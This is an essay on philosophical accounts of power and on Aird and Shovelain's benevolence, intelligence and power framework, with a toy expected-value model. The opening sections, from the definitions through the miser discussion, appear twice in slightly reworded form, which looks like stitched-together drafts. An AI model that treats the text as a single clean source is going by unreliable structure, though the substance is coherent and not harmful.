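# Power as the ability to carry out plans, and how it differs from intelligence and wealth

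## Goals, plans, means and the senses of "power"

Philosophers and social scientists mostly use "power" to mean an actor's capacity to bring about outcomes, often by getting other people to cooperate or give way. An actor is any person, group or institution that has goals and acts on them. Intelligence and wealth also help an actor bring about outcomes, so people tend to conflate the three in everyday talk and in some well-known definitions.

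Suppose a schoolteacher is given a billion dollars. The teacher is no more intelligent than before, but can now do much that was out of reach, such as endow a hospital or hire a hundred lawyers. One could say that the teacher's power has increased, or that only the teacher's wealth has, and that power will follow if the money turns out to be of use. The disagreement is partly about words, but resolving it requires distinguishing a few senses of "power".

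A goal is what an actor ultimately wants. A plan is the course of action the actor has chosen to reach that goal, and means are whatever the actor can use to carry out the plan, such as money, strength, allies or skill. Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain, in a 2020 essay on improving the long-term future, illustrate the difference between goals and plans with two people who both want to help future generations. One supports work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The other campaigns against nuclear power. They have different plans for the same goal, and they might also have exactly equal means, with the same savings and the same skill at persuading strangers.

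A plan can be a bad way to reach a goal. Suppose a campaigner wants to protect future generations and plans to do so by shutting nuclear plants. If the plants spare those generations more harm than they cause, the plan works against a good goal. A larger budget would only close the plants sooner, while better information about energy might change the plan. Goals and plans can be hard to tell apart, since the campaigner also wants the plants shut. A rough test is whether the campaigner would still want this after learning that it did nothing for future generations. If not, shutting the plants is part of the plan.

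The billion dollars adds to the teacher's means. It does not change the teacher's goals, and it changes the plans only if the teacher thinks of new ones that the money makes affordable. Whether it adds to the teacher's power depends on whether "power" refers to the means themselves, the ability they give, or control over other people.

### Means, ability and control

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of power as means in chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), where he defines a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". The good only has to seem good to the person pursuing it, so someone with a foolish aim can have as much power as someone with a wise one. Hobbes divides these means into natural and instrumental powers. Natural powers are outstanding faculties of body or mind, such as strength, good looks, prudence and eloquence. People acquire instrumental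 powers, such as riches, reputation, friends and good luck, through their natural powers or by fortune, and use them to acquire more. For Hobbes, the greatest human power combines the powers of many people, united by consent in one person or body, as in a state.

On this definition, the teacher's gift is an increase in power, but so is a gain in prudence, because Hobbes lists the mind's faculties as powers alongside money. He even includes the sciences, although he considers them a small power because few people can recognise them in anyone. With a definition this broad, saying that the teacher became more powerful but no more intelligent can only mean that one kind of power grew and another did not. Hobbes may not always have defined power so broadly. *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, which draws on his earlier writings, disputes that riches and friends count there as powers in the proper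 sense, and gives the natural faculties the most importance.

Most recent philosophers locate power in what an actor's means enable the actor to do, rather than in the means themselves. Steven Lukes (2005), in the second edition of *Power: A Radical View*, starts from John Locke's account of power as the ability to make or receive a change, and adds the ability to resist one. An actor can have this capacity without ever using it. Pablo Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, says that an actor has power over an outcome to the extent that the actor can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. Arash Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, speaks of the capacity to obtain what one might want. The word "might" makes the test conditional, so it concerns whether an outcome would come about if the actor favoured it.

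Abilities are harder to add up than money. Lukes compares a minister who can push through one favourite policy and nothing else with a colleague who can win on several issues. The colleague has more power if other things are equal, but they seldom are, because outcomes differ in importance. Anyone who speaks has the power to move currents of air, but that power is trivial. A judge who can pass a death sentence has more power than one who can choose only among a wider range of lighter sentences. Lukes concludes that comparisons of overall power always involve value judgments, chiefly about whose interests an outcome affects and how deeply. That seems right, and it means that the ability view gives no neutral measure of how much more powerful the teacher is now, although we can measure neutrally how much richer the teacher is.

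Control over other people is a still narrower sense of power. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl proposes that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would otherwise not do. Suppose a man on a street corner silently commands drivers to keep to the right, and they all do. Nobody would credit him with power over them, since they would have kept to the right anyway. But a policeman has power over drivers if he orders them to turn at a junction where most cars go straight on, and they turn.

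Dahl turns this into a measure. Let w be something A does and x a response by B. The amount of A's power over B, in respect of x and by means of w, is

M = P(x, given that A does w) − P(x, given that A does not do w).

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that probability, so M, the change in probability, is zero. A threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. Each value of M applies only to one response and one way of bringing it about, and Dahl admits that it helps little with wider comparisons. He can almost always get ten students to come in for a Friday afternoon examination, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying. He sees no way to say whether he or the police have more power without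 choosing an arbitrary scale.

Dahl calls resources the "base" of power and describes the base as inert and passive until someone exploits it. He uses "means" for the activity that exploits it, such as a threat or a promise. The billion dollars enlarges the teacher's base, but it gives the teacher power over a particular senator or shopkeeper only if the teacher can use it to make that person act differently than they otherwise would. David Baldwin, in *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* (2015), adds that power in Dahl's sense doesn't have to involve compulsion and is not zero-sum, so a buyer who gets a willing owner to sell a house would be exercising power.

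Measuring power by the difference that one actor makes is problematic. Abizadeh imagines three assassins pushing a car over a cliff with the victim in the trunk, where any two of them could manage it. The car would still fall without any one of them, so a test that requires a decisive contribution finds no power in any of them, though each clearly helped kill the victim. Dahl's measure also ignores what the actor wants. If a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, the request may drive the boy to go swimming when he would otherwise have stayed in. Dahl is prepared to call this "negative power", but Abizadeh would not call it power at all. A would-be leader who orders a march and is loudly refused has caused something to happen, but not what she wanted.

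Lukes treats having someone in one's power (*potestas*) as a special case of the power of things and persons to exist and act (*potentia*), using two Latin words from Spinoza. A hermit who can fell trees and build a cabin has ability but controls nobody. Not all theorists accept this view, however. Abizadeh's *The Grammar of Social Power* (2023) describes an ongoing dispute between theorists who reduce all social power to power over others and theorists who start from the power to effect outcomes. Pamela Pansardi argues in *Power to and power over* (2012) that within social life the two phrases describe different aspects of the same facts, because what people can achieve there depends on their relations with one another.

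### The miser and the rich prisoner

If power is an ability, it is easy to confuse with the resource that gives it (the vehicle fallacy) or with its use (the exercise fallacy). Peter Morriss warns against both in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, first published in 1987, and Lukes traces the underlying distinction to a 1975 book by Anthony Kenny. Whisky, for example, has the power to intoxicate. The alcohol in it is the vehicle of that power and a person getting drunk is its exercise, but an unopened bottle already has the power.

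Lukes argues that analysts who equate power with wealth or weapons commit the vehicle fallacy, and he cites the United States in Vietnam and in postwar Iraq, where military superiority did not amount to power. He attributes the exercise fallacy to political scientists, including Dahl, who equated power with winning when decisions are made. That criticism is too hasty when applied to Dahl's 1957 article, which defines power by what A *can* get B to do. Under this definition, the professor has power over Jones before making any threat. Baldwin defends Dahl by arguing that he kept the abstract concept separate from the working definitions that he and others adopted for particular studies. The criticism does apply to a study that simply counts victories.

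A miser who has a fortune but never spends it still has the power to buy a whole street. An observer who judged his power by his purchases would rank him with beggars, committing the exercise fallacy of equating power with its use. Abizadeh discusses the similar case of John Stuart Mill, who deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. Mill had that power even if he refused to use it.

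Hobbes reaches the opposite conclusion about the miser. He writes that riches are power when joined with liberality, because they procure friends and servants, but not without it, because they then fail to defend their owner and expose him to envy, "as a Prey". He seems to confuse having riches with using them, but I think a more charitable reading is possible.

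## Goals, plans, means and the senses of "power"

Philosophers and social scientists mostly use "power" to mean an actor's capacity to bring about outcomes, very often by getting other people to cooperate or give way. An actor is any person, group or institution that has goals and acts on them. Intelligence and wealth also help an actor bring about outcomes, so people tend to confuse the three ideas, both in everyday talk and in some well-known definitions.

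Suppose someone gives a schoolteacher a billion dollars. The teacher is no more intelligent than before, but can now do much that was previously out of reach, such as endow a hospital or hire a hundred lawyers. One could say that the teacher's power has increased, or that only the teacher's wealth has, and that power will follow if the money turns out to be useful. The disagreement is partly about words, but resolving it requires distinguishing a few senses of "power".

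A goal is the outcome an actor ultimately wants. A plan is the course of action the actor has chosen to reach it, and means are whatever the actor can use to carry out the plan, such as money, strength, allies or skill. In a 2020 essay on improving the long-term future, Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain illustrate the difference with two people who both want to help future generations. One supports work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The other campaigns against nuclear power. They share a goal but have different plans, and they might also have equal means, with the same savings and the same skill at persuading strangers.

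A plan can be a bad way to reach a goal. Suppose a campaigner tries to shut down nuclear plants to protect future generations, but the plants spare those generations more harm than they cause. A larger budget would only close the plants sooner, while better information about energy might change the plan. It can be hard to tell a goal from a plan, since the campaigner does want the reactors shut. A rough test is whether the campaigner would still want this after learning that it did nothing for future generations. If not, shutting the reactors is part of the plan.

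The billion dollars adds to the teacher's means but doesn't change the teacher's goals. It changes the teacher's plans only if the teacher thinks of new ones now that they are affordable. Whether it adds to the teacher's power depends on whether "power" refers to the means themselves, the ability they give, or control over other people.

### Means, ability and control

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of power as means in the tenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He defines a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". The good need only be apparent, so someone with a foolish aim can have as much power as someone with a wise one. Hobbes divides these means into natural and instrumental powers. Natural powers are outstanding faculties of body or mind, such as strength, good looks, prudence and eloquence. Instrumental powers, such as riches, reputation, friends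 and good luck, are those that people acquire through their natural powers or by fortune, and then use to acquire more. The greatest human power, he says, is that of many people united by consent in one person or body, as in a state.

By this definition, the teacher's gift seems to be an increase in power, but so is a gain in prudence, because Hobbes lists the mind's faculties alongside money. He even includes the sciences, although he rates them a small power because few people can recognise them in anyone. Under a definition this broad, saying that the teacher became more powerful but no more intelligent means only that one item on the list grew and another did not. Hobbes may not always have defined power so broadly. *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, a study that draws on his earlier writings, argues that in those writings riches and friends are not powers in the proper sense and that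 his analysis puts the natural faculties first.

Most recent philosophers locate power in what an actor's means enable the actor to do, not in the means themselves. Steven Lukes (2005), in the second edition of *Power: A Radical View*, starts from John Locke's account of power as being able to make or receive a change, and adds being able to resist one. Power in this sense is a capacity, which its owner may never use. Pablo Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, holds that an actor has power over an outcome to the extent that the actor can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. Arash Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes power as the capacity to obtain what one might want. The word "might" makes the test conditional, so it concerns whether an outcome would come about if the actor favoured it.

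Abilities are harder to add up than money. Lukes compares a minister who can push through one favourite policy and nothing else with a colleague who can win on several issues. The colleague has more power if other things are equal, but they seldom are, because outcomes differ in importance. Anyone who speaks can move currents of air, but that is a trivial power. A judge who can pass a death sentence has more power than one who can choose only among a wider range of lighter sentences. Lukes concludes that comparisons of overall power always involve value judgments, chiefly about whose interests an outcome affects and how deeply. That seems right, and it means that on the ability view "how much more powerful is the teacher now?" has no neutral answer, unlike "how much richer?"

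Control over other people is narrower still. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl says that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. In his examples, a man on a street corner who silently commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway, but a policeman who gets drivers to turn at a junction where most cars go straight on does have power over them.

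Dahl turns this into a measure. Let w be something A does and x a response by B. The amount of A's power over B, in respect of x and by means of w, is

M = P(x, given that A does w) − P(x, given that A does not do w).

His example is a student called Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so M is zero. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. Each value of M applies only to one response and one means of producing it, and Dahl admits that it helps little with wider comparisons. He can almost always get ten students to come in for a Friday afternoon examination, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying. He sees no way to say whether he or the police have more power without an arbitrary choice of scale.

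Dahl calls resources the "base" of power and describes them as inert and passive until someone exploits them. He reserves the word "means" for the activity that exploits them, such as making a threat or a promise. The billion dollars enlarges the teacher's base, but it gives the teacher power over a particular senator or shopkeeper only if the teacher can use it to change what that person would otherwise do. David Baldwin, in *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* (2015), adds that power in Dahl's sense need not involve compulsion and is not zero-sum, so a buyer whose offer persuades a contented owner to sell would have power over the owner in this sense.

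Measuring power by the difference that one actor makes has two problems. First, it can miss the power of people who act together. Abizadeh imagines three assassins pushing a car over a cliff with the victim in the trunk, when any two of them could manage it. The car would still fall if any one of them stopped pushing, so none of them has power by a test that requires a decisive contribution, though each clearly helped kill the victim. Second, Dahl's measure ignores what the actor wants. A father who asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn may cause him to go swimming when he would otherwise have stayed in. Dahl is willing to call this "negative power", but by Abizadeh's test it is not power at all. A would-be leader who orders a march and gets a loud refusal has also caused something she did not want.

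Lukes treats control over people as a special case of ability in general. He borrows Spinoza's Latin terms for the two, *potestas* for having someone in one's power and *potentia* for the power of things and persons to exist and act. A hermit who can fell trees and build a cabin, for example, has ability but controls nobody. Theorists disagree about how the two are related. Abizadeh's *The Grammar of Social Power* (2023) describes a rivalry between those who reduce all social power to power over others and those who start from the power to effect outcomes. Pamela Pansardi's *Power to and power over* (2012) argues that both phrases describe aspects of the same social facts, since even the "power to" do something refers to social relations.

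### The miser and the rich prisoner

If power is an ability, it is easy to confuse with the resource that gives it (the vehicle fallacy) or with its use (the exercise fallacy). Peter Morriss warns against both in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, first published in 1987, and Lukes traces the underlying distinction to a 1975 book by Anthony Kenny. Whisky, for example, has the power to intoxicate. The alcohol is the vehicle of that power, and someone getting drunk is its exercise, but the whisky in an unopened bottle already has the power.

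Lukes attributes the vehicle fallacy to analysts who equate power with wealth or weapons, and he cites the United States in Vietnam and in postwar Iraq, where military superiority did not amount to power. He attributes the exercise fallacy to political scientists, including Dahl, who equated power with success in decision-making. This criticism is too hasty when applied to Dahl's 1957 article, which defines power in terms of what A *can* get B to do. By that definition, the professor has power over Jones before making any threat. Baldwin defends Dahl by arguing that he kept the abstract concept separate from the working definitions that suit particular studies. The criticism does apply to a study that measures power only by counting victories.

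A miser with a fortune he never spends could still buy a whole street tomorrow. An observer who judged his power by his purchases would rank him with beggars, which is the exercise fallacy. Abizadeh discusses the similar case of John Stuart Mill, who deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. Mill had that power even if he refused to use it.

Hobbes takes the opposite view of the miser. He writes that riches joined with liberality are power, because they procure friends and servants, but that riches without liberality are not, because they fail to defend their owner and expose him to envy, "as a Prey". This seems to confuse having power with using it, though a more charitable reading is that the miser lacks a kind of power that takes years to acquire. He can buy houses whenever he likes, but he can't call on loyal friends when a mob is at his door, because winning them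 would have taken years of spending.

A miser's power also depends on whether he chooses not to spend or can't bring himself to. Gilabert counts power over oneself as a kind of power, and gives self-discipline as an example of what people have more or less of. A miser who longs to buy a warm coat but can't bring himself to spend the money fails the conditional test, because he favours the outcome and it doesn't come about. A contented miser with the same amount of money passes, because he would buy the coat if he wanted it.

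He may even have power over people without spending anything. Suppose his nephews, hoping to inherit, run his errands before he asks. Lukes thinks that an actor who gets results without having to act has more power because of it. Abizadeh agrees, and gives the example of a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out. Abizadeh reports that Brian Barry and Keith Dowding disagree, and attribute the good fortune of passive beneficiaries to luck. The nephews' case seems to support Abizadeh's view, because what they do depends on what the old man wants, and they would stop running errands if he no longer wanted them to.

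The rich prisoner has the opposite problem. She wants to spend her fortune, but the prison allows her no letters, visitors or contact with her bank. Measuring her power by her bank balance would be the vehicle fallacy. But it seems odd to say that she has lost every ability her money gave her, since releasing her would restore them all without making her any richer. Morriss distinguishes "ability", which covers what someone could bring about if certain conditions held, from "ableness", which covers the smaller set of things the person can bring about under actual conditions. The prisoner still has the ability to buy a newspaper company, but not the ableness. Lukes finds these terms artificial and prefers "context-transcending" and "context-bound" ability. Pansardi would drop the term "ableness", arguing that it simply means power in society.

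In a real prison, a guard might take bribes, which would restore some of the fortune's usefulness. How much would depend on the guard's price and on what other prisoners could offer. Keith Dowding (2008) raises a related objection in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, where he denies that the vehicle fallacy is a fallacy so long as resources are measured relationally. The power of money, for example, depends on its distribution. A thousand dollars buys a lot at an auction where the other bidders have ten dollars each, but little or nothing if they are millionaires. This is a fair correction to the view that counting resources is always a mistake, but the bank balance alone still does not measure the prisoner's power. Measuring the money in Dowding's way requires knowing what other people have and how they will respond, and he accepts that this makes strategic considerations part of the concept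 of power. The measurement then includes much of what Morriss wanted the word "ability" to cover.

Aird and Shovelain count wealth as part of power, which they define as the non-intellectual abilities and resources that help an actor carry out its plans. Money is one of their examples. Lukes, Morriss and Gilabert treat wealth only as an input to power. Gilabert lists economic resources, prestige, weapons and knowledge among the things an actor can use to exercise power. The two usages lead to different descriptions of the schoolteacher on the evening of the gift, neither of them mistaken. From here on, "means" refers to the money, strength, allies and skills themselves, "ability" to what an actor could do with them, and "power over" someone to control of that person. Where "power" stands alone, the definition in use is identified by author.

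## Power as the non-intellectual means to carry out a plan

In *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power*, Aird and Shovelain (2020) limit power to non-intellectual abilities and resources, such as wealth, political power, persuasive abilities and physical force. Knowledge, foresight and problem-solving also help an actor carry out plans, but Aird and Shovelain class them as intelligence. Hobbes, by contrast, counted the faculties of the mind among a person's powers, alongside riches and friends.

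Aird and Shovelain make this split because they want to judge whether an action, such as funding scholarships or helping a politician win office, would make the long-term future better or worse. Most such actions work by changing what other people and institutions do, so the two writers ask how an action would change each actor's benevolence, intelligence and power.

### The three factors and the island

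Benevolence, in their sense, is how well an actor's values fit the aim of improving the long-term future. Someone who cares about both present and future people is more benevolent than someone who cares only about present people. Their rough ranking runs from a person moved purely by impartial altruism, through a typical person with some self-interest and some common-sense morality, to terrorists, dictators and sadists. This differs from everyday usage, since a devoted nurse who never thinks about future generations might rank below a cold philanthropist who does. Benevolence also covers only ultimate goals, so the campaigner against nuclear power and the supporter of work on existential risk can be equally benevolent.

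Intelligence covers any intellectual abilities or factual beliefs that would help an actor make and carry out plans suited to its values. The abilities include learning, forecasting, rationality and coordinating with others. Because beliefs also count, a minister can become more intelligent in this sense by reading an accurate briefing, or less intelligent by absorbing misinformation, with no change in IQ.

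Power is then whatever else helps with the plan. Aird and Shovelain measure it against the plans an actor actually has, so it can be called plan-relative power. They added, in a footnote prompted by a comment from the researcher Carl Shulman, that the same resource can give one actor more of it than another. Their definition counts resources as power only if they would help, so it avoids the crudest form of the vehicle fallacy. For example, a fortune that a prisoner can't use adds little to her plan-relative power while she is locked up.

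Aird and Shovelain illustrate the three factors with a group of people on an island, where all that matters is that the group and its leader reach a lush forest and avoid a pit of lava. A benevolent leader wants to get everyone to the forest, while a less benevolent one may not care where the others end up, or may even want them in the lava. An intelligent leader knows where the forest and the lava are, picks a safe path and can solve problems on the way. A kind leader without that knowledge might walk everyone into the lava, believing the forest was there. A powerful leader has the charisma to make the group follow, and the strength, stamina and food to finish the journey. Without these, even a leader who has the right values and knows the right path may never reach the forest.

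Suppose the leader is holding the map upside down. Extra food would only help the group walk further towards the lava, while turning the map the right way up would lead them away from it. But if the leader wants the group dead, correcting the map is dangerous, because the leader would otherwise have led them to safety in the forest by mistake.

The actor can also be a company, a government or humanity. Aird and Shovelain warn that a group's benevolence, intelligence or power may not equal the sum or average of its members', since a company can pursue a goal that none of its directors or employees would put first.

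### Changing the plan or only carrying it out

Intelligence and power both help an actor carry out plans, and Aird and Shovelain say that one could merge them as "capability". They keep the two separate because differences in intelligence are more likely to also affect which plan an actor chooses, whereas differences in power mostly affect how well the actor carries it out. In doubtful cases, one can therefore ask whether more of an ability would tend to change the plan or only its execution.

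Applied strictly, the test would misclassify money. The schoolteacher with a billion dollars will probably make different plans, because endowing a hospital is now affordable. But money changes the plan by adding options, while intelligence can change it even when the options stay the same, by showing the actor which one best serves the goal. With this refinement, wealth usually counts as power. Aird and Shovelain note an exception for money spent on research analysts, whose advice can improve the choice among options.

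Persuasiveness is harder to classify. Aird and Shovelain list it under power and treat charisma the same way in the island example. If the nuclear campaigner becomes more charming, she will have the same plan and more followers, so the test supports this classification. But persuading people also takes some understanding of what they believe and why, which is an intellectual ability. A campaigner who works out why engineers disagree with her may win more of them over, or she may discover that they are right. A good voice and a trustworthy face belong under power, and insight into an audience belongs under intelligence, so the test gives no clear answer for persuasiveness as a whole.

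Aird and Shovelain list the ability to coordinate with others under intelligence, but by the test it looks like power. An organiser who gets forty volunteers to the right place on time is helping to carry out a plan that someone may have chosen long before. The intelligence label makes more sense for institutions. Gil (2021), in *Key characteristics for evaluating future global governance institutions*, applies the framework to world governments and similar bodies, and treats internal coordination as part of how competently they decide. An institution chooses its plans by coordinating its parts, so better internal coordination can change the plan. A government may be unable to leave the status quo if every part can veto a decision, while a government in which a handful of people decide everything can act fast but may leave bad decisions unchecked. Coordinating with outsiders is closer to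 power, and Gil counts a military alliance as power, but it is unclear where to put the diplomatic skill that wins the alliance.

In a comment below the essay, Aird says he would put willpower under power, because it helps an actor execute its plans. He adds that it could arguably go under benevolence, because it affects which values an actor in effect acts on. Suppose a man resolves every January to give away a tenth of his salary and has spent it all on himself by March. If he does want to give, he lacks the power to carry out his plan, but if his spending shows what he values, he is less benevolent than he thinks. We can't use the test to choose between these descriptions, because it requires us to know the actor's goals already and is meant only to separate intelligence from power.

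The example of cruel people with a lot of self-control gives some support to Aird's first answer. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann discuss a widely used psychopathy checklist with two groups of items. One group covers traits such as cruelty, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsivity, reactive anger and a lack of realistic goals. They think that people who score high on the first group and low on the second are probably more dangerous than people who score high on both. If so, self-control makes a cruel person more effective without making them kinder, as one would expect of a kind of power. However, the comparison does not isolate willpower, because having realistic goals is closer to good planning, and it rests on Althaus and Baumann's judgement rather than a measurement.

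Status is easier to classify, though it shows how the factors affect one another. Aird and Shovelain say that gains in benevolence and intelligence might raise an actor's prestige, which in effect adds to power because it helps the actor influence others. A forecaster whose predictions keep coming true has a skill, which counts as intelligence, and a reputation, which counts as power. Her reputation could last for years after she lost the skill in old age.

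High status can also change plans for the worse. Gil quotes Bryan Caplan on Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was planning to invade. Caplan blames the concentration of power, partly because people in totalitarian regimes are afraid to pass on bad news. Stalin's power over his subordinates therefore made his beliefs less accurate. Aird and Shovelain count accurate beliefs as part of intelligence, so by their definition his power made him less intelligent. Their test concerns what an ability tends to do, so a case like this does not refute it, but it does show that we can't always assume an actor given more power will choose plans as good as before.

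### The argument for raising intelligence before power

Aird and Shovelain use the difference between choosing and carrying out plans to argue that raising an actor's intelligence is more reliably good than raising its power. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The good or harm an actor does depends on what it values, which plan it chooses and how well it carries the plan out.
2. More power improves the execution and mostly leaves the choice of plan alone.
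3. So more power makes a good plan do more good and a bad plan do more harm, whether the plan is bad because of the actor's values or because of a mistake about the facts.
4. More intelligence also improves execution, but in addition it helps the actor find plans that fit its values.
5. So a well-meaning actor with a harmful plan may correct course if it becomes more intelligent, but may only go faster in the wrong direction if it becomes more powerful.
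6. An actor with bad enough values becomes more dangerous with either.

So increasing intelligence is good in a wider range of actors than increasing power. According to Aird and Shovelain, raising an actor's intelligence can do harm if its benevolence is below some threshold. Raising its power can do harm if its combination of benevolence and intelligence is below some threshold, which is harder to meet. They think that raising benevolence will very rarely do harm, however weak or ill-informed the actor is.

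They apply this to policymakers. Giving information about emerging technologies to officials who want to benefit all countries and generations is probably good, but giving it to nationalistic or short-sighted officials may be bad. Helping an official gain influence requires more caution, because an official might want to benefit everyone and believe that this means speeding up technological progress as much as possible. If that belief is wrong, promoting them would do harm, whereas a good briefing on the risks might help.

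Aird and Shovelain do not know where the thresholds lie and expect them to depend on the kind of intelligence or power in question. It might be safe to teach a selfish but not sadistic military government about global priorities research (the study of which problems matter most) but unsafe to teach it about biotechnology. This makes the rule more plausible but less useful, since applying it requires predicting what a particular actor would do with particular knowledge. Their ranking also assumes that the improvements are equally easy to achieve. In reply to a reader, Aird guesses that teaching someone specific facts is easier than improving their general critical thinking, so the kind of improvement may matter more than which of the three factors it belongs to.

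A threshold of benevolence also requires a way to tell how benevolent an actor is. Althaus and Baumann argue that this is hardest with the most dangerous people, who have the motive and skill to hide their malevolence. Many dictators convinced people that they were selfless visionaries. Malevolent traits are usually measured with interviews and questionnaires, which a clever person can easily manipulate. This weakens the practical case for giving either intelligence or power to people who merely seem well-meaning.

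Some improvements, such as a better forecasting method, can be adopted by every organisation. *Disentangling "improving institutional decision-making"* (Lizka V, 2021) discusses these with a similar model, in which an institution's benefit is roughly its value-alignment times its decision quality times other factors, including the scope of its power. If an institution's aims are harmful, better decisions make it do more harm. Lizka V guesses that the average institution has slightly beneficial aims, because institutions exist to benefit someone and seldom set out to hurt anyone. But a few very harmful ones could outweigh the rest. Lizka V's examples are the farming industry and research that makes pathogens more dangerous. So giving every actor more intelligence might not be good overall, even if it would be good in most of them.

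### A toy model

A small model makes the argument easier to check. It is an illustration added here and does not come from Aird and Shovelain.

Suppose a well-meaning actor picks a helpful plan, worth +1, with probability p, and otherwise picks a harmful plan, worth −1. The actor carries out whichever plan it picks with probability q, and a plan that fails is worth nothing. The expected value, which is the average result weighted by probability, is

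q × [p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1)] = q(2p − 1).

Choosing better plans raises p, and executing them better raises q. Power raises only q. The table starts from an actor who picks the helpful plan 40% of the time (p = 0.4) and succeeds in carrying out the chosen plan half the time (q = 0.5).

| Change | p | q | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Execution twice as likely to succeed | 0.4 | 1 | −0.2 |
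| Much better choice of plan | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Slightly better choice, better execution | 0.41 | 0.6 | −0.108 |
| Better execution only | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.12 |

Doubling q doubles the harm, while raising p to 0.6 turns the harm into a benefit. Below the threshold of p = 0.5, where helpful and harmful plans are equally likely, more power (a higher q) makes the outcome worse.

That threshold holds only if harmful plans do as much harm as helpful plans do good. It is higher where a mistake could be catastrophic. If a harmful plan is worth −3 and a helpful one is worth 1, the actor needs to pick the helpful one more than three-quarters of the time before extra power is good on average. An actor who is right 70% of the time would do net harm, since 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 before multiplying by q.

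The fourth row of the table is an objection to the claim that more intelligence is good in a well-meaning actor. Intelligence, as Aird and Shovelain define it, also helps with execution, so it raises q as well as p. If p rises only from 0.4 to 0.41 while q rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected value falls from −0.1 to −0.108, so the actor does more harm despite being more intelligent and equally well-meaning. With p at 0.41, any q above about 0.56 makes the expected value lower than it was originally. A real case might be the anti-nuclear campaigner taking a course in running campaigns. She learns a great deal about petitions and press releases but almost nothing about energy. If her plan is in fact harmful, the course leads her to do more harm by helping her close more reactors.

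Aird and Shovelain could reply that they claim only that raising intelligence will "often (but not always)" be valuable. They also compare it with raising power, and the comparison holds up. If money alone had raised q to 0.6, the value would have been −0.12. For the same gain in execution, a well-meaning actor always does better, or less badly, if its choice of plan improves too. But their threshold for intelligence depends only on benevolence, which is too simple. Making a fully benevolent actor more intelligent can do harm if it mostly improves execution and the actor remains more likely than not to pick a harmful plan. In the model, this can no longer happen once p passes 0.5.

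Aird and Shovelain have another possible reply. They expect more intelligent actors to be better at predicting, reducing and monitoring the risks of their own plans, which neither p nor q represents. An actor who watches the results might abandon a harmful plan halfway through. If that cut the damage from −1 to −0.8, the troublesome case would improve from −0.108 to about −0.037, which is better than the starting point. So whether a modest gain in intelligence helps a misguided actor depends on the kind of gain, and getting better at noticing mistakes is much safer than getting better at carrying out plans.

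Aird and Shovelain also say that when an actor is below the threshold for power, extra power tends to do more harm the more intelligent the actor is. That is right for an actor with bad values, who picks more damaging plans as its judgement improves. It is less convincing for a well-meaning actor who is merely mistaken. In the model, raising q by 0.1 does 0.06 of harm if p is 0.2 but only 0.02 if p is 0.4, so extra money does less harm when it goes to the better-informed of two misguided altruists. The claim would hold for such actors only if the more intelligent one could also do much more with the same money.

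Making an actor more benevolent might even do harm in some cases. Lizka V imagines an incompetent animal welfare group whose campaigns turn the public against whatever cause it takes up. If the group starts to care more about farmed animals, arguably an improvement in its values, it may turn the public against the cause where losing support does the most damage. In the toy model, one could multiply the expected value by a number v for how strongly the actor cares about the long-term future. With p at 0.4 and q at 0.5, raising v from 0.5 to 1 changes the result from −0.05 to −0.1. Lizka V guesses that such institutions are rare, or short-lived, or have little effect, but admits that this could be badly wrong. The guess is plausible for groups that fail visibly, but less so for groups whose harm is slow and hard to trace, as much of the harm to future generations would be.

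Among other simplifications, the model treats the choice of plan and the chance of success as independent, although choosing well partly means choosing something one can do. It would also be misleading for an actor with bad values, because it would imply that an incompetent terrorist does as much good as a competent one does harm, when most bungled attacks just fail.

### Governments and the people in charge

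Gil keeps Aird and Shovelain's definition of power but renames intelligence "competence", which more naturally covers things like a government's internal coordination. Gil also adds two characteristics, stability and scope.

Stability is the extent to which an actor's values will stay the same and its competence and power will not fall. A benevolent government might use surveillance technology or military equipment responsibly, but its successor might not, so Gil warns against strengthening even a benevolent government if its values could easily turn bad. The toy model suggests that if the successor would do as much harm with the same means as the present government does good, strengthening the government is a mistake when the successor is more likely than the present government to use them.

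Scope is the share of civilisation under an actor's authority and the extent of its control. Aird and Shovelain define power as a set of means, which even a hermit with an axe and a plan to build a cabin has. Scope is much closer to power over people, which their definition does not emphasise. Gil compares two futures. In the first, an actor with no human values controls everything. In the second, such an actor controls 95% and a well-meaning actor controls the remaining 5%. The second is far better, even though the bad actor might be almost equally good at carrying out its plans in both. Gil concedes that in most situations reducing an actor's scope might be the same as reducing its capabilities.

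Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) also considers whom to strengthen, discussing "empowering responsible actors" without using the three-factor framework. The essay concerns a possible intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems would rapidly speed up AI research. It recommends that the people in charge be cooperative, thoughtful, humble, morally serious, competent and emotionally stable, and that they act for the whole of society and not seek power for themselves. Most of these traits fall under benevolence or intelligence in Aird and Shovelain's scheme, so the advice is close to theirs, which is to give power to actors who already have enough of both.

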